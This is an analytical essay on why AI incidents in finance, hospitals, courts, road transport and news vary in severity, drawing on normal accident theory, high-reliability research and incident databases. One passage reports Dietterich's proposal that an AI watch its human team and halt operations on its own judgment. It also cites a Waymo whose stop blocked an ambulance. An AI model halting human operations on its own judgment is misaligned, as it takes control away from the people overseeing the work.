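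The design would still be a good model for comparing function-based and capability-based threat modeling. Two teams could each list, say, 30 possible failures for the same group of hospitals, one starting from what hospitals do and the other from what the AI can do. A year later, people who had seen neither list until then would match the hospitals' incidents to both and rate each incident's severity. Keeping the lists the same length would prevent either team from getting more matches just by listing more failures, and shuffling would show how many matches to expect by chance. The studies of hospital FMEA came close to this, but they had no competing list.

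Model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's intended uses and limits, give some evidence of what developers foresee. Allmendinger and colleagues report that Rao and colleagues compared model cards with recorded incidents and found that developers and researchers pay little attention to fraud and manipulation. Yet fraud and manipulation have made up a growing share of incidents every year since 2021. A model card is not a full threat model, but this mismatch suggests that people who know a model's capabilities well may still overlook how criminals will use it.

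### Why some harms never reach a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident has to get through before anyone can count it: someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and report it, and then the report has to be picked up by a database and judged to fit the definition. If half of the incidents that reached each stage got through it, only one in 64 would be counted.

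Small differences between functions therefore compound across stages. Suppose, for illustration, that an error in diagnosis has a 50% chance of passing each stage and an error in billing has a 40% chance. The share of diagnostic errors that reach the database would then be nearly four times the share of billing errors that do. A gap like this would make the lift too low if it occurred among minor errors and too high if it occurred among severe ones.

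Press attention affects most of these stages. An incident is likely to be recorded if it is sudden and dramatic, clearly involves AI, and harms someone who speaks English and is willing to talk to reporters. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, while others rise and fall or decline. A decline may reflect less harm or just less press interest. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in the study of filings, so they do little to fill the gaps.

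Editors' choices also affect the counts. At least 15 of the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press for cases that other countries' media had missed. The search preserved cases that might otherwise have been hard to find, but a similar search in any other country might have produced as many. Some incidents are also added years after they happen. The same batch includes a February 2023 failure of Google's earthquake alerts in Türkiye, so the count for any past year can keep growing.

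Missing exposure data can make a trend look worse than it is. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often Americans discussed suicide or self-harm with chatbots, and how often the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
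| All such conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

More people probably received harmful responses from chatbots, but each conversation had become safer. Someone who saw only the database would conclude instead that chatbots had become much more dangerous. The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. Allowing for the uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimate a probability of about 59% that use had grown while harm per conversation fell.

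They could not do the same for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and failed attempts mostly go unreported, so nobody knows the total number of attempts needed to calculate a rate. Malicious actors are the largest group in MIT's tracker, and for much of that group there is no good way to tell whether AI has become more dangerous or attackers are making more attempts.

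Some harms never become an event. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) call the AI Incident Database's definition "eventy", because a risk has to materialise before it counts. Two years after the launch, the editors had a backlog of submissions that described real concerns but no specific incident, and they now label these "issues". Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to challenge it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. Granting credit is part of finance's core function, so a database that misses such cases leaves out evidence for the claim. It also leaves out slow damage to supporting functions, such as a newspaper's gradual loss of advertising revenue,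 and nobody knows which omission is larger.

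## What research on reliable organizations says about where failures turn severe

False quotations in a New Jersey judge's decision went uncorrected for about three weeks and did little lasting harm. A permission on one engineer's computer helped thieves take $6.3 billion from Binance. Incident records seldom explain why some errors do far more harm than others. Researchers have asked the same question about nuclear plants, aircraft and warships since the 1970s. They explain the difference less by an organisation's purpose than by how its parts connect and what its staff do when something looks wrong.

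### Normal accidents

In 1979, more than half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on his own theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow traces the accident to four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them, but the combination produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse.

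Perrow's normal accident theory holds that serious accidents are inevitable, though rare, in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, meaning that one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that nobody can stop an error in between. A loosely coupled system has slack, so people can delay a step, change the order or find a substitute.

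| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Complex interactions** | Nuclear plant | University |
| **Linear interactions** | Dam | Assembly line |

A dam failure is easy to understand but hard to contain. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled also pose a dilemma about who should control them. Fast, rigid processes need central control, but often only the people closest to the work can make sense of an unexpected interaction. Perrow doubts that an organisation can fully meet both needs, and argues that society should redesign, shrink or abandon some of the most dangerous systems.

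Taken strictly, the theory covers few famous disasters. Perrow attributes Challenger, Chernobyl and Bhopal to large, avoidable mistakes rather than unforeseeable interactions. Gas from a chemical plant killed at least 4,000 people at Bhopal, yet Perrow learned from Bhopal how hard it is to have a catastrophe. The US government later counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly but weren't, because other conditions were missing, such as a large population nearby with no warning.

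Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least 24 times in 2026 without injuring anyone. A severity rating based on the harm that occurred partly measures luck.

### Placing the five institutions

Perrow lists banking, financial systems and hospitals as both complex and tightly coupled. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book for health-care staff, adds that many health-care organisations are complex but only hospitals are tightly coupled. The other placements in the table are judgements based on Perrow's criteria.

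| Institution | Interactions | Coupling | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Complex | Tight | Firms depend on one another, and some transfers are impossible to reverse |
| Health care | Complex | Tight in hospitals, looser elsewhere | Treatments interact, and a very sick patient cannot wait |
| Road transport | Mostly linear | Tight within a car, loose between cars | A driver has seconds to react, but a crash rarely causes others far away |
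| Courts | Complex | Mostly loose | Judges can pause or reverse a case, although jail takes effect at once |
| News media | Complex | Mostly loose | Outlets copy one another's errors but can also correct them |

AI can change an institution's place in this table. Human drivers make mistakes separately, but the cars in a robotaxi fleet share software, so one flaw can affect them all. Perrow calls such a shared component a common-mode connection and counts it as a sign of complexity. Apple's summaries of news alerts tightened the coupling in news because they reached readers without an editor checking them first.

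Coupling also varies within an institution. A surgeon cannot undo a cut, but an insurer that refuses to pay for rehabilitation can reverse its decision months later.

### A third predictor

Coupling is therefore a different predictor from function or capability. An analyst who uses it looks for places where an error can spread before anyone stops it, whether the work there is core or supporting and whether the AI is powerful or simple. In the simplest case,

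harm = loss per minute × minutes until someone stops it

Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a switch that stopped trading after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million, lowering it from level 4 to level 3 on the MIT FutureTech scale without changing the firm's function.

Normal accident theory is most useful for explaining the Binance case, where attackers used a supporting tool as a step toward making transfers that nobody could reverse. By contrast, invented court cases affect a court's core work, but the opposing party, the judge and a higher court all have time to notice them, and the harm has rarely exceeded level 1.

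Binance's function still explains why it held $6.3 billion that could be stolen. An institution's function largely determines how much it can lose, while coupling affects how much of that it loses before anyone can act.

These examples are weak evidence, because it is easy to call a system tightly coupled after it has failed badly. A proper test would score each system's coupling before any failure occurs. Perrow cites a study that measured complexity and coupling at chemical plants and supported the theory, so such scoring is at least possible.

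Analysts can also overestimate how closely systems are connected. Many computer systems failed when the year 2000 began, including some cash machines and traffic lights, but the failures stayed isolated. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that failures in teams of people and AI rarely stay isolated, and that fixing one technical part often leaves the underlying causes in place. It bases this on a conceptual model of how the risks interact, which cannot show how often failures cascade.

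Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that complexity and coupling matter but find Perrow too pessimistic. They agree that backup systems can add complexity and even cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of metal added to a Michigan reactor for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, causing part of the core to melt. But designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or loosen the coupling. They can limit harm without predicting its cause, just as lifeboats are useful whatever sinks the ship. A one-hour hold on very large withdrawals would have given Binance's staff time to respond to the first alarm, provided the attackers could not switch the hold off.

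### How some organisations avoid disaster

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed likely to have disasters but rarely did. Karlene Roberts describes the first three in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The researchers used intensive case studies because they did not yet know enough to write a useful questionnaire.

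They called these high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. Such organisations cannot depend on trial and error, because the first error may be the last trial. Later work summarised their habits in five principles:

- **Preoccupation with failure:** Staff study small errors and near misses, and treat a long quiet period as a reason to look harder.
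- **Reluctance to simplify:** They look for underlying causes and welcome people who question the obvious explanation.
- **Sensitivity to operations:** Someone always has a current picture of what is happening.
- **Commitment to resilience:** Teams practise dealing with surprises.
- **Deference to expertise:** In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem decides, whatever their rank.

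On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, though Dulac and colleagues point out that the sailor cannot order one to go ahead. An institution could similarly let any staff member stop an AI's decision but require more authority to approve one.

Binance had to work out how to revoke access while the theft was under way. A team that had practised for such an attack might have saved much of the money. The principles explain the size of the loss better than Binance's function does, because practice might have reduced the loss without changing that function.

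### The trouble with studying success

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system, and found that high-reliability theory explained them less well. Perrow, who is not a neutral source, says this was because the organisations often failed to learn from accidents. They had their own interests to protect, and people can consider only so much information. Sagan also argued that backups and safety devices may do more harm than good.

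Roberts concedes that most of this research has a more basic problem, because it starts by choosing organisations already thought to be reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 organisations do dangerous work, 10 of them have excellent records, and researchers find that nine of those 10 hold regular drills. This doesn't show that drills prevent accidents, because the other 90 may hold them just as often. If 81 of them do, the share is 90% in both groups, and drills don't explain the better records.

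Perrow makes the same complaint about accident investigators, who blame whatever conditions they find without visiting plants that had those conditions but no accident. Lists of famous AI incidents have this flaw too, since they include the distracted operator in Tempe but not the distracted operators whose cars never hit anyone.

Dulac and colleagues add that the original studies do not refute Perrow, because the organisations studied were not very complex or tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so they have time to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. Safety was also close to being the main goal in these organisations, whereas most organisations have to balance it against other goals. A bank, for example, has to prevent fraud while still making payments for its customers.

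### What happened when hospitals tried it

Hospitals have tested the five principles more than any other institution discussed here. *High Reliability Organization (HRO) Principles and Patient Safety* (Vogus, Lee and Mossburg, 2025) reviews the evidence on behalf of a US health agency. In one study, which Vogus also co-wrote, nursing units that scored one point higher on a seven-point measure of the principles had 25% fewer medication errors and 37% fewer patient falls.

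These are correlations, so something else, such as better staffing, could have improved both the scores and the results. Errors are also hard to count. Because the principles encourage staff to report mistakes, a hospital that adopts them could record more errors even if it makes fewer.

Other results come from hospitals' accounts of their own programmes. The University of Mississippi Medical Center reported improvements of about 10 to 60%, depending on the measure. In 38 programmes in the US veterans' health system, a tool based on the principles led staff to stop more than 128,000 potentially inappropriate medications. Neither result shows what would have happened without the principles.

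In a survey of 46 hospitals in a children's hospital network, 80% described themselves as "approaching high reliability" and none placed itself at the beginner level. A follow-up study compared the hospitals' answers with an index of serious harm to patients. Only higher safety-culture scores were associated with less harm. Scores for leadership, process-improvement methods and overall reliability were not. A hospital's claim to follow high-reliability principles is therefore weak evidence that its patients are safer.

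Adoption can also be uneven. At a Canadian children's hospital, most interviewees could point to measures that reflected the first three principles, but resilience and deference to expertise were less common. Managers often aimed the changes at nurses, who had limited power to change what doctors did. This matters for AI because a nurse who sees that an automated alert is wrong needs the authority to act on it. None of these studies tested AI, but they suggest that training staff in the principles would not be enough to make a tool like Epic's sepsis model safe.

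### Is the core protected or exposed?

In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James D. Thompson argued that organizations try to shield their technical core, the part that does their main work, from outside disturbance. A factory keeps spare materials so that a late delivery doesn't stop production. A power company offers cheaper electricity at night to even out demand, and a full hospital gives its beds to the most urgent cases first. Other departments deal with suppliers, customers and regulators so that the core can work steadily.

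Thompson was writing about uncertainty, not accidents, but his idea supports two opposed predictions about AI. One is that severe failures will enter through neglected supporting work, because organisations protect their core best. The other is that AI placed inside the core will bypass this protection, because spare materials and priority lists keep disturbances out but do little about mistakes that start inside.

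The Binance theft fits the first prediction. The attackers apparently got in through engineers' computers and an internal assistant, without stealing the wallet keys. The prediction explains the route to a level 4 loss better than Binance's function does, since its function mostly explains why the thieves wanted to get in.

The death in Tempe fits the second prediction, since Uber's software was doing the core work itself and only a distracted operator was there to catch its mistake before the car hit the pedestrian. Judge Wingate's order in Mississippi also fits, because drafting orders is core work for a court, but it did little lasting harm because courts had other ways to correct it.

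A database could test the two predictions if it recorded both where a failure entered and where it did harm. The four letters used for the five institutions do not distinguish between the two. They classify the Binance theft as an attack on a core function, even though the attackers got in through a supporting tool. If many severe cases followed that pattern, the claim about core functions would be true but would still mislead a planner who inspected only the AI that does core work.

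### When risky habits become normal

Even good safeguards can weaken. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Vaughan called this normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a breach of safety rules because it has not yet caused a disaster. This can happen without bad intentions, as it did with the managers who approved the launch believing it was safe.

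*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) identifies four causes of normalized deviance. Commercial pressure puts the burden of proving danger on the people who want to wait. Past success gives false confidence. Warnings get lost between departments, and regulators grow too close to the companies they oversee.

Uber's test programme shows how little past success can prove. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If no one dies in *n* trips, the true death rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, using the usual 95% confidence limit. For 50,000 trips, that is about one death per 17,000 trips. The theory explains how an operator whose job was to watch the road could come to look away so often. The car's function cannot explain this, because it was the same on every trip.

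The idea of "practical drift" may partly reconcile Perrow with the high-reliability researchers. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) explains it as the slow movement of daily work away from written procedure. An organisation may operate safely for years while this happens, because it has slack, until an emergency demands a fast, coordinated response that staff no longer know how to give. High-reliability research describes the safe years and how to prolong them, while normal accident theory describes what can happen once the slack is gone.

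### From Dietterich to the 2026 papers

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich applied this research to AI early, in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). He argued that people and AI should together form a high-reliability organisation, in which the AI watches for near misses and sends problems to the right person. He also wanted the AI to monitor the human team for complacency and overconfidence, and to be able to halt operations if it found them. Perrow might object that this adds another interacting part. Halting can also be unsafe, as when a Waymo stopped in an Austin street and blocked an ambulance.

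His most useful lesson is that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be reliable. Police in South Wales used facial recognition at 15 public events and found 234 people with outstanding warrants, but they also had 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of the alerts were wrong. Officers at an event may have time to check each alert, but an officer who gets one from a body camera while facing someone believed to be armed does not. The same error rate can be a nuisance in one place and deadly in another. The difference comes from coupling, which neither the function of policing nor the capability of the software would reveal.

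The 2026 papers express less confidence that organisations can make themselves reliable. Barkett and colleagues argue that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster, because the pressures that cause the drift also affect how it interprets the results. They recommend safety teams that can delay a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship, and outside investigators who publish their findings in full. They write mainly about the companies that build AI, not the hospitals and courts that use it, but a hospital that relies on a developer's assurances is also exposed if the developer drifts.

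The three cases Barkett and colleagues chose to study were all disasters, so, as they acknowledge, the cases do not show how often this kind of organisational drift ends in failure.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) emphasise that before famous disasters, people usually knew about the risks but did not act on them. Unlike Dietterich, they pay little attention to making the AI more robust. They treat safety as a property of the whole system, including staff, incentives and procedures, and argue that a high score on a technical test cannot show that the system is safe. For example, Epic's second sepsis model scored better than the first, but researchers still had to find out whether staff could handle the alerts and whether patients benefited.

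One of Kroll and colleagues' examples fits less well. It is the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which used medical costs to estimate patients' needs. According to Kroll and colleagues, its developers worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it. That is a failure to recognise a risk, so a company that acted on every risk it knew about could have made the same mistake.

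### Harm without a failure

All these theories concern failures, but Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI damages the "core functions" of civic institutions even when people use it as its designers intended. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, also stresses that the damage they describe does not depend on misuse.

They argue that whether AI is right or wrong, fewer people learn the work well enough to teach it to others. When it is right, staff get less practice and their employers value them less, and when it is wrong, someone has to find and repair the mistake.

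Institutions also use AI for decisions whose reasons people used to be able to question. A patient whose insurer uses AI to deny a claim may learn only that the cost has gone up. Software also can't replace a person who would risk their career to object to an order. Hartzog and Silbey contrast software with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged a computer warning of American missiles to be false and did not pass it on.

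Their third concern is that AI isolates people who need to work together. They cite a survey in which about half of the workers who received sloppy AI-generated work from a colleague then saw that colleague as less creative, capable and reliable.

UnitedHealth's nH Predict shows how such harm could occur without an error. Staff reportedly risked discipline if patients' stays differed from the tool's projections by more than 1%. Even if every projection were accurate, this rule would leave little room for anyone's judgement about the patient. A label such as "payment" or "treatment" doesn't capture this loss of judgement, but the theory offers no way to rate its severity.

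Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. He thinks they compare AI with ideal courts, universities and newspapers instead of the flawed ones that exist. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer, for example, has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints the abstract of his reply.

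This is a strong objection to the claim that institutions lose either way. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers than those without it. But the trial did not test whether using AI would make radiologists worse at reading scans alone, the harm Hartzog and Silbey predict. In court cases, chatbots may give people without lawyers help they could not get elsewhere, but those people also file most of the invented citations in Charlotin's American cases.

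Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both articles for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that Perlman used Claude to help draft the reply. Horwitz considers Perlman's question somewhat beside the point, because Hartzog and Silbey care about the roles and relationships within an institution, not just its results. But he also thinks people began to lose respect for institutional roles and rules long before AI. On that view, AI speeds up a decline that other things started.

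If Hartzog and Silbey are right, some of AI's worst harm does fall on core functions, as claimed. But this harm is gradual, with no date or malfunction for a database to record, so it would not change the lift. Some of it might also be recorded as something else. If a radiologist who has grown dependent on AI misses a tumour while the system is down, the hospital will probably record a human error.

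Hospitals could measure the loss directly by testing radiologists without AI every year and comparing them with radiologists at similar hospitals that never adopted it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that unaided detection fell from 74% to 70% at the hospitals with AI and stayed at 74% at the others. Radiologists at the hospitals with AI would then miss 40 more cancers in every 1,000 whenever the system was unavailable. The comparison would also answer Perlman's question, because the baseline would be real hospitals, not ideal ones.
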